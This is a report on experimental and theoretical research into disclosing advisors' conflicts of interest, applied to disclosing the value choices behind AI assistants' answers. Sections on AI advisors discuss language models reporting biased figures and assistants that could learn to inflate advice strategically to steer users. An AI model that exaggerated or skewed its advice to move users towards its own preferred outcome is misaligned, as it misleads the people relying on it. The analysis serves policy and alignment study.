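# Conflict-of-interest disclosure research and what it suggests about disclosing the value choices of AI systems

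## Disclosing a conflict of interest, and disclosing the values behind an AI's answer

An advisor has a conflict of interest when their own interests clash with their duty to the person they advise. The most common remedy is disclosure, in which the advisor tells that person about the conflict and leaves them to take it into account. Psychologists and economists have tested disclosure in experiments since the mid-2000s, and several of these showed that it can leave the person worse off than if the advisor had said nothing. The experiments used human advisors, but people now also take advice from AI systems, often on questions that facts alone do not settle. A developer that wants to be open about the values behind this advice may well turn to disclosure.

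### The advisor on commission

Suppose a client is choosing between two funds for her $40,000 in savings. Her financial advisor earns a commission of $200 if she buys the first and $1,600 if she buys the second, and he recommends the second. He is the advisor and she is the recipient, terms that also apply to a doctor and a patient. He has a duty to recommend whichever fund is better for her and a financial interest in recommending the second, which would earn him $1,400 more. He may have good reasons for his recommendation, but the conflict comes from his position, so it would exist even if he had recommended the first fund.

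*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011), a short review of the research, points out that the interest behind a conflict of interest is often material but can also be power or status. *Regulation Best Interest*, the US federal rule for brokers who make recommendations to ordinary investors, defines a conflict as any interest that might incline the broker "consciously or unconsciously" towards a recommendation that is not disinterested. The word "unconsciously" matters because a commission can bias an advisor who sincerely believes his own advice, and a client who thinks of conflicts only as temptations to lie will underestimate that bias.

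In this case, disclosure means that the advisor tells the client, before she decides, that he earns more from the second fund. She may then discount his advice, which means moving her judgment away from it because he may be biased. Suppose he predicts that the fund will return 7 percent a year, and she would have guessed 4 percent without him. If she trusted him fully, she would settle on 7. Because she knows about the commission, she settles on 5. Whether 5 is the right figure depends on how much the commission changed his prediction, which he has not told her and may not know.

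The client also has to consider what the advisor will think if she goes against the advice. Cain raises this question, among others, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a doctoral dissertation on disclosure that opens with a similar advisor, whose employer owns shares in the company she recommends.

### How disclosure became the usual remedy

Loewenstein and his co-authors found that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest in business, government, the media and universities include disclosure, and some contain nothing else. Auditing shows how this came about. An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of its investors, but the company pays the bill. Cain recounts that by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often from the same clients, so a firm that gave an unfavourable audit risked losing its more lucrative work. That year the Securities and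 Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, required audit firms to reveal how much each client paid them and for what services.

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001 after overstating its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had neither corrected nor exposed the errors. Stock analysts did no better. Less than a month before the bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed Enron still rated its stock "Buy" or "Strong Buy". Analysts worked for investment banks that were seeking business from the companies the analysts rated. Across the market, the ratio of "Buy" to "Sell" recommendations rose from about six to one in the early 1990s to about fifty to one by the end of the decade.

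The U.S. Congress, in the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, responded with disclosure on a large scale. Section 501 called for rules, within a year, under which analysts would disclose conflicts in their public appearances and brokerage firms would disclose them in research reports. The list was specific. It covered:

- any shares or debt the analyst held in the company under discussion;
- any payment the firm had received from that company;
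- whether the company was a client, or had been one in the previous year;
- whether the analyst's pay for the report depended on the firm's investment-banking revenue.

A whole title of the Act, Title IV, bears the heading "Enhanced Financial Disclosures".

Besides requiring disclosure, the Act barred audit firms from selling bookkeeping, actuarial work, management services and several other services to the companies they were auditing, and it banned most personal loans from companies to their own directors and executives. Regulation Best Interest similarly combines disclosure with other requirements for brokers. Brokers must disclose material conflicts in writing, at or before the moment of the recommendation, and firms must reduce some conflicts and eliminate others, such as sales contests that reward staff for selling particular securities within a limited period. The SEC's *Standards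 of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Conflicts of Interest* (2022), a bulletin by the agency's staff, lists commissions among the common sources of conflict and states that disclosing conflicts is not enough to meet a firm's obligations.

Medicine relied on disclosure more heavily. Doctors disagreed sharply about gifts and sponsorship from drug companies, but most medical societies could agree on disclosure. Loewenstein, Sah and Cain observed in *The Unintended Consequences of Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, a commentary for doctors, that by 2012 almost all medical journals required authors to disclose their conflicts. The commentary explains that disclosure appeals to people of very different politics because it acknowledges a problem, needs little regulation and costs less than the alternatives. The journalist James Surowiecki was more critical of Wall Street's fondness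 for disclosure. In a 2002 passage that Cain quotes, he attributed it to the fact that "it requires no substantive change".

Disclosure was convenient, but people also expected it to work in two ways. The recipient, once warned, would discount the advice. The advisor, foreseeing this, would avoid conflicts in the first place or find a credible way to show that they had not affected the advice. Evidence from outside advice-giving supports the second expectation. After statistics were published on which cars tended to roll over, manufacturers quickly changed their designs, and after Los Angeles began to post hygiene grades for restaurants, food-borne illness fell. In both cases, most of the change came from the businesses whose records were made public. Some supporters went further, including Philip Hart, a U.S. senator, who argued in 1975 that disclosure was a sufficient response to conflicts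 of interest in politics because it let voters judge whether a conflict had influenced an official and let the official decide what to do about it.

Cain lists three conditions for the first route to succeed. Recipients must be able to estimate whether and how much the conflict has influenced the advice, and they must be able to correct for that influence. The disclosure itself must also not cause harm that recipients fail to correct.

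### What the experiments found

Experiments have cast doubt on each of these conditions. For the journal article *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people advise others on the value of a jar of coins. Advisors with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when the conflict was disclosed, and recipients did not discount the advice enough to make up for the bias. In later experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, an advisor recommended one of two die rolls. Recipients who learned of the advisor's stake trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it.

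*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews later experiments in which disclosure reduced bias when recipients received feedback and advisors had reputations to protect, when recipients could punish bad advice, or when advisors worked under a professional norm of putting the client first. Cain and Banker doubt that these results carry over to a real clinic or brokerage. They argue that the experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the advisor was lying, whereas a biased doctor usually believes what she tells her patient. Their objection is reasonable, but Cain also helped run the earlier experiments that the newer ones called into question, so readers may want to discount it slightly.

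### Eight percent

The advice in these studies was mostly about questions with a right answer, such as how much the coins in the jar were worth or which die roll was worth more. Much of the advice people ask AI systems for is about questions that don't have one.

Suppose a user who earns $50,000 a year asks an assistant what share of her income she should give to charity. The assistant answers 8 percent, which comes to $4,000.

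Part of that answer rests on facts, such as what $4,000 would accomplish at a good charity, whether her household could still pay the rent and meet an emergency on what remains, and whether the gift would reduce her tax bill. The assistant may be wrong about any of these, and better evidence would correct it. The rest of the answer weighs duties. The user has obligations to her family and, on most moral views, some obligation to strangers in need, and evidence about charities or household budgets cannot settle how much one should yield to the other. A value choice is a decision of this kind, which an answer contains but the facts do not settle.

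People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether to give, as some invented figures show. Suppose everyone accepts that another $1,000 would do twenty times as much good for strangers as for the user's own family. A user who counts a stranger's good at a tenth of her family's will give the money away, because twenty times a tenth is two, which is more than the one unit of good her family would lose. A user who counts it at a fiftieth will keep the money, because twenty times a fiftieth is only 0.4. A reply of 8 percent fits some weights and not others, and a user who sees only the number cannot tell which weights produced it, or even that it depends on weights.

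Facts and values are not always easy to separate. Whether a parent has "enough savings for an emergency" depends partly on facts that can be looked up, such as the cost of a broken boiler or three months without work. It also depends on a value judgment about how much risk she may let her children run to help people she will never meet.

The assistant, unlike the financial advisor, earns no commission, so it can make a value choice about the user's donations without a conflict of interest. A value choice and a conflict of interest can also occur together, since a company might have a commercial reason to prefer answers that please its customers. But calling both "bias" makes them too easy to confuse. The advisor's $1,400 gives the client a reason to suspect that his advice departs from what is best for her, whereas the assistant's weighting gives the user a reason to check whether she shares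 it.

### Two ways to disclose a value choice

A value disclaimer is a sentence in an answer where the assistant tells the user that the answer rests on a value choice. After "8 percent", the assistant might add: "This figure depends on how much weight you give strangers compared with your own family, and someone who weighs them differently could reasonably choose a higher or lower share."

A developer value statement is a company's public document describing the values it trains or instructs its model to follow. Some developers publish long ones, which might include a sentence such as "We want our assistant to consider the interests of people outside the conversation as well as the user's."

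The disclaimer and the value statement differ in almost everything that mattered in the experiments. The user sees the disclaimer while she is deciding, attached to the one number she asked about, and the advice and the warning come from the same source. The company writes the value statement in advance for all conversations. Many users will never open it, while journalists, regulators and rival companies may read it closely. Even a user who had memorized it would have trouble working out from the sample sentence why the answer was 8 percent and not 3 or 15.

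The Sarbanes-Oxley Act contains rough parallels to both a value disclaimer on an AI's answer and a developer's value statement. An analyst who discloses on air that he owns the shares he is recommending attaches a warning to a particular piece of advice, as a value disclaimer would. Section 406 has companies disclose whether they have adopted a code of ethics for their senior financial officers, and explain why if they have not. Like a developer's value statement, a published code lets outsiders compare conduct with a declared standard, but it was not meant to help an investor decide about a particular stock. The parallel is loose, since an analyst's shareholding is an interest and an AI's weighting of duties is not, but it suggests that the two forms of disclosure should be judged on different evidence.

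Either form can be specific or vague. "This answer reflects certain values" would be a boilerplate disclosure, a standard warning that bias is possible without saying in which direction or how much. The sample disclaimer above is better because it names the two things being weighed, but it also leaves out which way the assistant leaned. A fuller version would add that 8 percent gives strangers more weight than many people in the user's position give them, if that were true and the developer could know it.

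Both forms differ from a notice that AI wrote a text. "An AI system generated this answer" gives only the text's origin, which a user who has just typed her question into a chat window already knows. It contains nothing about strangers or family. If readers turn out to trust a text less when it carries such a label, that would be evidence about their attitude to machine authorship, not about what users do when they learn which way an answer leans.

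The commission case has two parties, but the charity case has at least three: the model that produces the 8 percent, the company that trained it, and the user who has to decide. In the experiments, disclosure led human advisors to give more biased advice, since they can feel that a warning relieves them of responsibility. A model may not respond this way, though the people who build it might. The other two effects, correcting too little for the bias and feeling pressed to follow distrusted advice, arose in recipients. Users could show both, though they may feel less pressure if they see no need to spare a machine's feelings. Would disclosing the values behind an AI's answers produce any of these effects, and in which of the three parties would each appear?

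## Theory of disclosed bias: interests, values and how much to discount

Medical researchers have argued for years over whether a belief can be a conflict of interest. The answer affects how far the research on commissions applies to an AI's value choices, since the assistant that recommends giving 8 percent earns nothing from that advice. Economists avoid the question by defining bias, in their standard model of advice, as any difference between the outcomes the advisor and the recipient want, whether it comes from a commission or a moral view. The model can also be used to calculate how much the recipient should discount the advice.

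### Is a belief a conflict of interest?

Many journals treat some non-financial interests as conflicts of interest. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, cite a study in which 57 percent of a set of core clinical journals required authors to disclose at least one kind of "non-financial conflict of interest". The term can cover friendships and rivalries, religious and political views, loyalty to a school of thought, and pursuit of a reputation.

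Those who favour the term "non-financial conflict of interest" argue that beliefs distort research much as money does. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) collects the arguments from 206 publications. A committed researcher may choose the analysis most likely to confirm her view, leave out results that contradict it and play down the study's limits. The review also describes three articles on abortion that Sage journals retracted, partly because authors with links to pro-life organisations had declared no conflict. Reviewers also found errors in the data analysis, which would have been a problem whoever had written the articles.

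Ioannidis and Trepanowski (2018), in *Disclosures in Nutrition Research*, made a similar case for nutrition. Single foods usually have tiny effects on health, and most of the evidence is observational, so opinion has more room to shape conclusions. They wanted researchers to declare a wide range of interests, most of them non-financial. Critics replied in *Are disclosures in nutrition research really any different* (2018) that conflicts of interest affect nutrition research no differently from other fields.

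Of the 206 publications that Bauer and colleagues reviewed, 198 (96 percent) accepted that non-financial interests can be conflicts of interest. This is limited evidence of wide agreement. The reviewers searched only for articles that a medical database had indexed under "Conflict of Interest", so they missed writers who discuss belief and bias without using the term, and they acknowledge that this may have skewed the count. In addition, close to half of the publications were opinion pieces, such as editorials, commentaries and letters.

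Bero and Grundy oppose the term "non-financial conflict of interest". They argue that there is substantial evidence that commercial sponsorship biases research at every stage, and that focusing on researchers' beliefs distracts from it. Other critics in the review by Bauer and colleagues object that every researcher has beliefs and ambitions, so a category broad enough to include them would mean the same as "bias". To meet this objection, one publication in the review proposed that authors declare a belief only if it is relevant to the topic, likely to make a substantial difference and hard to change. A religious view would then need declaring in a paper on assisted dying, but rarely elsewhere.

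Officials can also apply the label "conflict of interest" to one side only. Lenzer (2016), in *When is a point of view a conflict of interest?*, reported in the medical journal *BMJ* that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration had rejected advisors who raised concerns about the safety of drugs and devices, while relying on advisors with ties to industry. The agency could not name any advisor it had excluded for being too enthusiastic about a product.

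Bero and Grundy (2018), in *Not All Influences on Science Are Conflicts of Interest*, call the label "conflict of interest" an "ethical shorthand" for several different influences on research. They seem right about the label, though they do not claim that beliefs are harmless. They want stricter disclosure of real conflicts, along with policies that go beyond disclosure, and they want other interests handled separately, through fair representation and accountability. If that separate approach were applied to an AI assistant, people would ask who chose the weights it gives to different values, who can challenge those weights, and whether the developer has published them.

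### How values differ from money

A firm can remove a financial stake by paying the client's advisor a flat salary. He would then have no financial reason to prefer the second fund, and he could still give advice. A developer cannot remove the weights from the assistant's answer in the same way, because any share the assistant recommends implies some weighting of strangers against family. Even if the assistant declined to name a share, the user might keep giving whatever she gives now. *Conflict Disclosures In Nutrition Research*, a blog post by Sharma, a researcher who declares his own work for industry, calls the financial conflict perhaps the easiest kind to declare and manage.

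A client who knows about her advisor's commission also knows which way to correct. If the advisor earns more from the second of two funds, she should lean towards the first. Disclosing an AI system's values often doesn't tell the user which way to correct, especially when the developer's statement lists values that can conflict, such as concern for strangers and respect for the user's own commitments.

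No client wants her advisor to earn an extra $1,400 at her expense. When the bias comes from an assistant's values, though, its size depends on the person who receives the advice. A user who gives strangers' interests the same weight as the assistant does should not discount its advice at all. If a warning led her to give 6 percent when 8 percent matched her own values, the disclosure would have made her decision worse. Another user, who gives strangers' interests much less weight, might be right to cut the same 8 percent to 2.

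The two cases also differ in whether the advisor does anything wrong. An advisor who recommends the worse fund because it pays him more breaches his duty to the client, and telling her about the commission does not excuse him. The assistant breaches no obvious duty by weighing strangers' interests, since it has to weigh them somehow. It would be at fault if the user had told it her own weights and it had used different ones without telling her. One author in the review by Bauer and colleagues similarly argued that other interests may give grounds to suspect bias, but money also damages trust in a professional role.

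Most value choices are therefore not conflicts of interest in the way a commission is, though a survey covered later in this report measures how much people distrust ideological stakes too. But the user may still give a share that does not suit her, and she should correct it by the same amount whether or not anyone did wrong.

### A model of biased advice

Most later theory builds on the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An advisor knows something that the recipient does not and sends her a message about it. She then chooses an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because the message costs nothing to send and she cannot verify it. The action the advisor wants her to take differs from the one she prefers by an amount *b*. This difference could come from a commission or a moral conviction.

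Suppose the user will give between 0 and 10 percent of her income. Let *s* be the share that would suit her best, given the facts and her own weights. Before she asks for advice, every share in the range is equally likely to be *s*. The assistant knows *s* and she does not. The assistant gives strangers slightly more weight than she does, so it aims to have her give 1 percentage point more than *s*. This is all it means to say that the assistant "prefers" the higher share. With the range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the difference is *b* = 0.1.

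If she gives *a* percent, her loss is (*a* − *s*)² and the assistant's is (*a* − *s* − 1)². Squaring makes a large miss much worse than a small one. She knows that the assistant aims 1 point too high, so its bias is already fully disclosed.

The assistant still cannot usefully tell her the exact share, because no exact number would stay both honest and believed for long. If she believed its number, it would say 6 percent whenever 5 suited her. She knows about the extra point, so she would subtract it. An assistant that foresaw this would say 7, she would have to subtract 2, and so on.

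A vaguer message can be credible. If the assistant tells her only "below 3" or "above 3", she gives the middle of the range she hears, which is 1.5 percent or 6.5 percent. When the share that suits her, *s*, is 2.5, the assistant would like her to give 3.5. That is 2 points from 1.5 and 3 points from 6.5, so the assistant does best by telling the truth. The line falls at 3 because when *s* is exactly 3, the assistant would like her to give 4, which is halfway between 1.5 and 6.5.

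The assistant can use at most two ranges, of 3 and 7 points. The halfway condition has to hold at every dividing line, so each range must be 4*b* points wider than the one below it, or 4 points wider here. Three ranges would have to be more than 0, 4 and 8 points wide, which adds up to more than 12 points on a 10-point scale.

The usual measure of her error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss. With no advice she would give 5 percent, and her error would be about 2.9 points. With "below 3" or "above 3" it is about 1.8 points. The vagueness harms the assistant too, because her choice now misses its preferred share by about 2.0 points by the same measure.

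Crawford and Sobel showed that the recipient does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. With a difference of 0.4 points, the assistant can use four ranges, and with 0.1 points it can use seven. Once the difference reaches 2.5 points, the assistant can convey nothing.

### A tilt that stays put

All of this assumes that the assistant adjusts its messages to what the user will do with them. Suppose instead that training has pushed every answer up by 1 percentage point, regardless of what the user knows. When 7 percent suits her, the assistant says 8. If she knows about the shift, she subtracts 1 and her error is zero.

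If she doesn't know the bias and takes the number at face value, she is off by 1 point, which is still less than the 1.8 points she faces with a strategic assistant whose bias she knows exactly. So how useful disclosure is depends less on the size of the bias than on whether the advisor reacts to it.

To subtract a bias, a user needs to know its direction and size. A boilerplate disclosure gives neither, so she can only leave the number alone or guess. Suppose the number is 1 point too high. If she guesses that the bias is downward and adds 1 point, her error doubles to 2 points. If the disclosure gives only the direction and she subtracts 3 points to be safe, her error is also 2 points, which is worse than if she had left the number alone.

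In the charity example, the user also can't tell from the sample disclaimer how much to discount the answer. A developer could not fix this by adding "this answer is 1 point too high", because the answer is 1 point too high for some users and exactly right for others. A better disclosure would state how much weight the answer gives to strangers. The assistant could tell her that the 8 percent figure follows from counting a stranger's good at a tenth of her family's, and what share would follow from a fiftieth. She could then choose the answer closer to her own view and would not need to discount.

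A recipient who knows the direction and size of a bias can estimate its influence on the advice, which is the first of Cain's three conditions for disclosure to work. Correcting for that influence is easy when the advice is a percentage and harder when the advice is simply to buy the second fund. Whether disclosure does harm depends on how the advisor reacts. Cain expects advisors to exaggerate to offset the discounting they foresee. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the recipient sees through the exaggeration and only loses precision, but Cain's recipient is also misled because she discounts too little.

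### When disclosure makes advice less precise

Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, used cheap talk theory to ask whether advisors should have to reveal their bias. They compared mandatory disclosure with a situation in which the recipient can learn about the bias only from the advisor's unverifiable messages. In many of the cases they studied, both advisor and recipient were better off without mandatory disclosure.

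The charity example shows how this can happen. Suppose the user knows that the assistant's preferred share differs from hers by 1 point, but thinks it equally likely to be higher or lower. If the assistant recommends 6, her preferred share is equally likely to be 5 or 7, so her best choice is 6. The assistant gets its preferred share by naming it, so it has no reason to exaggerate. Her choice is 1 point away from her own preferred share, except near the ends of the scale, where she does a little better.

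If a regulator makes the assistant reveal that it leans upward, the user starts subtracting from its numbers and the assistant starts inflating them. The assistant ends up reporting only "below 3" or "above 3" instead of exact numbers. The user's error in each situation, in points, is as follows:

| Situation | Strategic assistant | Fixed tilt |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| She knows the size but not the direction | 0.9 | 1.0 |
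| She knows the size and the direction | 1.8 | 0 |

The same disclosure doubles her error with the strategic assistant and removes it with the fixed tilt.

Li and Madarász's result is limited: according to *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022), both sides gain from secrecy when the recipient does not know the direction of the bias and the bias is not too large. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) adds that the recipient must mind large errors sufficiently more than small ones. Li's earlier working paper, *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, found that when recipients did not know the direction, disclosure never benefited them or the advisor. Recipients also did better when the possible biases were more evenly balanced. A patient who has no idea whether her doctor tends to overtreat or undertreat may be in this position.

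### Which assumptions fit an AI assistant

The most important assumption is that the advisor is strategic. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with eight language models as advisors. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1, its own bias and the payoff rule, and then sent a message to a recipient who wanted to know the number. Without further hints, the models stated the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff rather than be honest made almost no difference. This is the fixed tilt, which a recipient who knows its size can subtract.

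Some of the models could have given ranges. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory predicts, GPT-5.5 stated a correct range in 65 to 80 percent of its messages and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 84 to 99 percent. The older models in the test never did. But the recipient was a statistical program that had already learned how each model's messages related to the truth, so vagueness could only hurt the advisor. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment does not show what the models would do if vagueness helped the advisor. The researchers also gave each model its bias as a number. A bias from training has no stated size, and it might be 1 point in a question about charity and 4 points in a question about caring for an elderly parent. The report later discusses whether models change their advice when they learn that the recipient knows their bias.

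Training could also make an assistant behave strategically over time, even if it plans nothing in a single conversation. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studied an advisor that learns by trial and error which messages get the recipient to do what the advisor prefers. When the two sides' preferences differed, the advisor never settled on a fixed way of communicating. In simulations, it gave nearly exact information below some threshold but kept inflating it, and it sent the same message for everything above the threshold. Both sides still did better than in the best outcome Crawford and Sobel's theory allows.

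That result is encouraging, but the recipient in the study always knows the advisor's current policy and adjusts to it at once. If a developer regularly retrained its assistant on whether users followed its advice, the same inflation might occur, and users might not adjust in time. Someone who had learned to subtract 1 point might need to subtract 2 after the next update. This extrapolates from a simple learning algorithm to large language models, so it deserves little weight until it is tested directly.

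Li and Madarász also assume that the advisor knows the truth perfectly. The assistant may know what charities achieve, but it has to guess how secure the user's job is and how much she cares about strangers. In an unfinished draft, Li and Liu model an advisor who can withhold information but cannot lie, and who sometimes has no information to give. They show that mandatory disclosure then hurts the recipient if the bias is small and the advisor is unlikely to be informed, and otherwise helps her.

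Disclosing a bias can harm a user by changing how she interprets silence. Suppose she is deciding how much to donate, and an assistant that has disclosed that it favours charitable giving says nothing about layoffs in her industry. She may suspect that it is hiding bad news and cut her donation, when it had no information about the industry. If she had not known which way it leaned, she would have read less into the silence.

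The assumption that the recipient cannot learn the direction of the bias fits an AI assistant less well than it fits a doctor. A patient usually hears a doctor's recommendation once, whereas researchers can ask the same assistant the charity question a thousand times, varying the user's income and family, and publish what they find. A developer that kept the direction secret to preserve precise advice would be relying on nobody running such tests. But a user who had never seen the results would still have to decide without knowing the direction of the bias.

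The model of a disclosure rule also assumes that the disclosure is true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues let advisors choose what to reveal about their own bias, and found that a single advisor would never disclose it truthfully when the disclosure affected the advice that followed. When two advisors competed for the job, truthful disclosure became possible, and in some cases it left the recipient better off than no disclosure. AI developers also compete for users, but an advisor in this model knows its own bias exactly, whereas a developer may not know which way its assistant leans on a question until someone measures it.

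## Experiments on how advisors behave after disclosing

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the recipient sees through the advisor's exaggeration. Real recipients may not, and real advisors usually feel some duty to the people they advise. Researchers have therefore run experiments with people in both roles to test how disclosure affects the advice.

### The coin jars

Much of the later research responds to an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in 2005. The figures here come from the account in Cain's dissertation. The researchers recruited 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University and randomly assigned each to be an advisor or a recipient for the whole session. In each of six rounds, the advisors examined a jar of coins up close and wrote down a suggested value. The experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each recipient, who then saw the jar for about ten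 seconds from three feet away and wrote down an estimate. Only the advisors knew that every jar held between $10 and $30.

A recipient earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value. She earned 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing if she was more than $5 out. The advisor's pay depended on the condition:

- With aligned pay, he earned more when her estimate was accurate, on the same scale as hers.
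- With an undisclosed conflict, he earned more the further she overshot the true value, up to $5.50, and she did not know this.
- With a disclosed conflict, he had the same incentive to push her estimate up, and a note in large bold type under his suggestion told her that his pay depended on how high her estimate was.

After writing his suggestion, each advisor also gave a private estimate of the jar's value, which earned him up to $2 if it was accurate. The researchers could therefore compare what an advisor told the recipient with what he believed. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the results, averaged over the rounds, were as follows:

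| | Aligned pay | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Recipient's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and recipient's estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of recipient's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Recipient's payoff | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
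| Advisor's payoff | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggestion by $4.00, a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent level. The advisors' private estimates hardly changed, so they knew they were exaggerating. Their suggestions exceeded those estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by $7.10 when it was disclosed.

Recipients discounted the advice by about $2.50 more after the warning, which did not make up for the extra $4.00. Neither this increase in discounting (p = 0.11) nor the increase in recipients' estimates (p = 0.19) was statistically significant, but the increase in their errors was. The fall in recipients' payoffs (p = 0.052) and the rise in advisors' payoffs (p = 0.07) narrowly missed significance.

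Recipients who had received a disclosure estimated $18.14 on average, almost exactly the true figure of $18.16, but still did worst because their individual estimates were far off, some too high and others too low. The average was accurate because two errors cancelled out. Students tended to undervalue jars of coins, so even advisors with aligned pay suggested too little, and conflicted advisors' inflated advice pushed recipients' estimates back up. The same cancelling explains why an undisclosed conflict cost recipients only 5 cents a round compared with aligned pay.

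To remove this effect, Cain recalculated everyone's payoffs using the private estimates of the advisors with aligned pay as the jars' values. Under this adjustment, disclosure reduced recipients' earnings by 47 cents a round and raised advisors' earnings by 52 cents, both significant differences. The adjustment is reasonable, but it scores recipients against estimates that were wrong and did not determine their actual pay. The evidence that disclosure made the advice worse is stronger than the evidence that it made recipients poorer.

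In each of the last three rounds, everyone learned the true value of the current jar after the recipients had written their estimates. Each advisor also saw the estimate a recipient had made from his suggestion for the previous jar. Recipients earned no more in these rounds than in the earlier ones, though Cain acknowledges that they had little time to learn in three rounds.

### House prices

Cain and his colleagues designed a second experiment to address two weaknesses of the coin-jar study. Recipients had known very little about the jars, and people undervalued them, so a recipient who sensibly discounted inflated advice could end up further from the truth. This time 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university, which had sold for between $175,000 and $200,384. Recipients saw a photograph, a map and details such as floor area and year of construction. Advisors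 also saw the tax-assessed value and the recent sale prices of comparable homes.

Each recipient kept the same advisor for all four rounds, so an advisor who misled her risked losing her trust. The advisors also had to copy out the disclosure by hand. In a fourth condition, advisors with aligned pay disclosed that their pay depended on accuracy.

Advisors with aligned pay suggested house values of about $204,000 whether or not they disclosed how they were paid. Advisors with a conflict suggested $236,137 on average when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they disclosed it. Privately, both groups of conflicted advisors thought the houses were worth between $203,000 and $204,000.

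Disclosure therefore raised advisors' suggested estimates by about $19,000. Recipients discounted the advice by only about $14,000 more, though this time the increase in discounting was significant. Recipients' own estimates rose from $221,209 to $229,605, which could be due to chance. Their payoffs fell significantly, from $1.37 to $0.87 a round, compared with $1.86 when the advisor had no conflict. Advisors earned $0.31 more with disclosure, but the difference was not significant.

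Disclosure also made the advice more varied. The standard deviation of the suggestions, a measure of their spread around the average, was about $36,000 when the conflict was hidden and $56,000 when it was disclosed. Disclosure probably led some advisors to exaggerate much more and left others almost unchanged.

Keeping the same advisor for four rounds and learning the previous house's sale price in the last two rounds did not prevent any of this. More rounds might have helped, but Cain points out that advisors also learn from feedback, and that professionals give advice far more often than their clients receive it. Most home buyers never find out what the houses they turned down sold for.

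### Why a warning can make advice worse

These results have two main explanations. One is strategic exaggeration, in which the advisor inflates his advice to offset the discounting he expects. Suppose he wants the client to believe that a fund will return 7 percent, and he expects her to take off 2 points once she knows about his commission. He tells her 9. The other is moral licensing, in which he says 9 because he has told her about the commission and now feels that it is up to her to protect herself. This explanation doesn't depend on whether he expects her to discount his advice.

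The two main experiments cannot show whether advisors inflated their advice to offset the discounting they expected or because disclosing made them feel entitled to exaggerate (moral licensing). In both experiments, disclosure inflated the advice by more than it increased recipients' discounting. Moral licensing could explain the excess, but so could advisors overestimating how much recipients would discount.

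The first two of the four studies in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined strategic exaggeration and moral licensing as ways disclosure can make advice more biased. According to Cain and Banker, advisors in one of the studies rated how ethical it was to give advice they knew to be wrong about the number of jelly beans in a jar. These ratings measure licensing more directly than a price does, because they show whether disclosure changes what advisors consider acceptable. The last study tested whether seeing biased advice next to unbiased advice helped recipients.

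Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used a model by the economists Levitt and List to show why theory alone cannot predict which way disclosure will push an advisor. The advisor's satisfaction with an action is the sum of two terms:

*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

*W* is the money the advisor gains from action *a* when the amount at stake is *v*. *M* is the moral value of the action to him, which is negative if the action is dishonest. *M* depends on the norms, *n*, and on how much scrutiny the action will receive, *s*. Disclosure increases scrutiny, which makes dishonesty feel worse, but it may also change the norm to something like "buyer beware", which makes dishonesty feel less bad.

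Suppose an advisor would earn $2 by exaggerating but would need $3 to overcome his moral reluctance, so he stays honest. Disclosure raises that amount by $1 because he faces more scrutiny, and lowers it by $2.50 because it loosens the norm against exaggerating. He now needs only $1.50, so he exaggerates. If the looser norm had lowered the amount by only 50 cents, disclosure would have made him less willing to exaggerate than before.

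### Repeating the result

FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online replication atlas, lists one replication of the 2011 paper, published by Sah in 2019, and classes it as successful. Sah had advisors recommend house prices to recipients who knew less than they did, and the advisors again gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict. She found little or no support for the idea that disclosure made recipients guess higher, guess less accurately or discount the advice more. When she pooled her results with the original study's, however, recipients were financially worse off with disclosure.

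Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found the same effect on advisors with a different task. They showed 97 advisors a grid of 900 dots and told them that exactly 409 were filled in. Each advisor's recipient saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing the number of filled dots to within 10. The advisor earned $5 if the recipient's guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high.

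Advisors who disclosed their pay gave advice that was 92 dots too high on average, compared with 29 dots for those who kept it secret. With disclosure, the share of advisors whose advice was too high for the recipient to win by following it rose from 33 to 67 percent. Recipients who knew about the conflict said they trusted the advice less, but their guesses were 100 dots too high on average, so as a group they did not discount it. Advisors earned $6.09 with disclosure and $3.53 without. Recipients earned $0.65 with disclosure and $1.37 without, but that difference was not significant.

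The effect on advisors has appeared in experiments with coins, houses and dots, although the same few researchers ran all of them. In each one, the advisor could not refuse the conflict of interest, the recipient could not penalise him, and he had no professional standards to uphold. Changing those conditions often changes the result.

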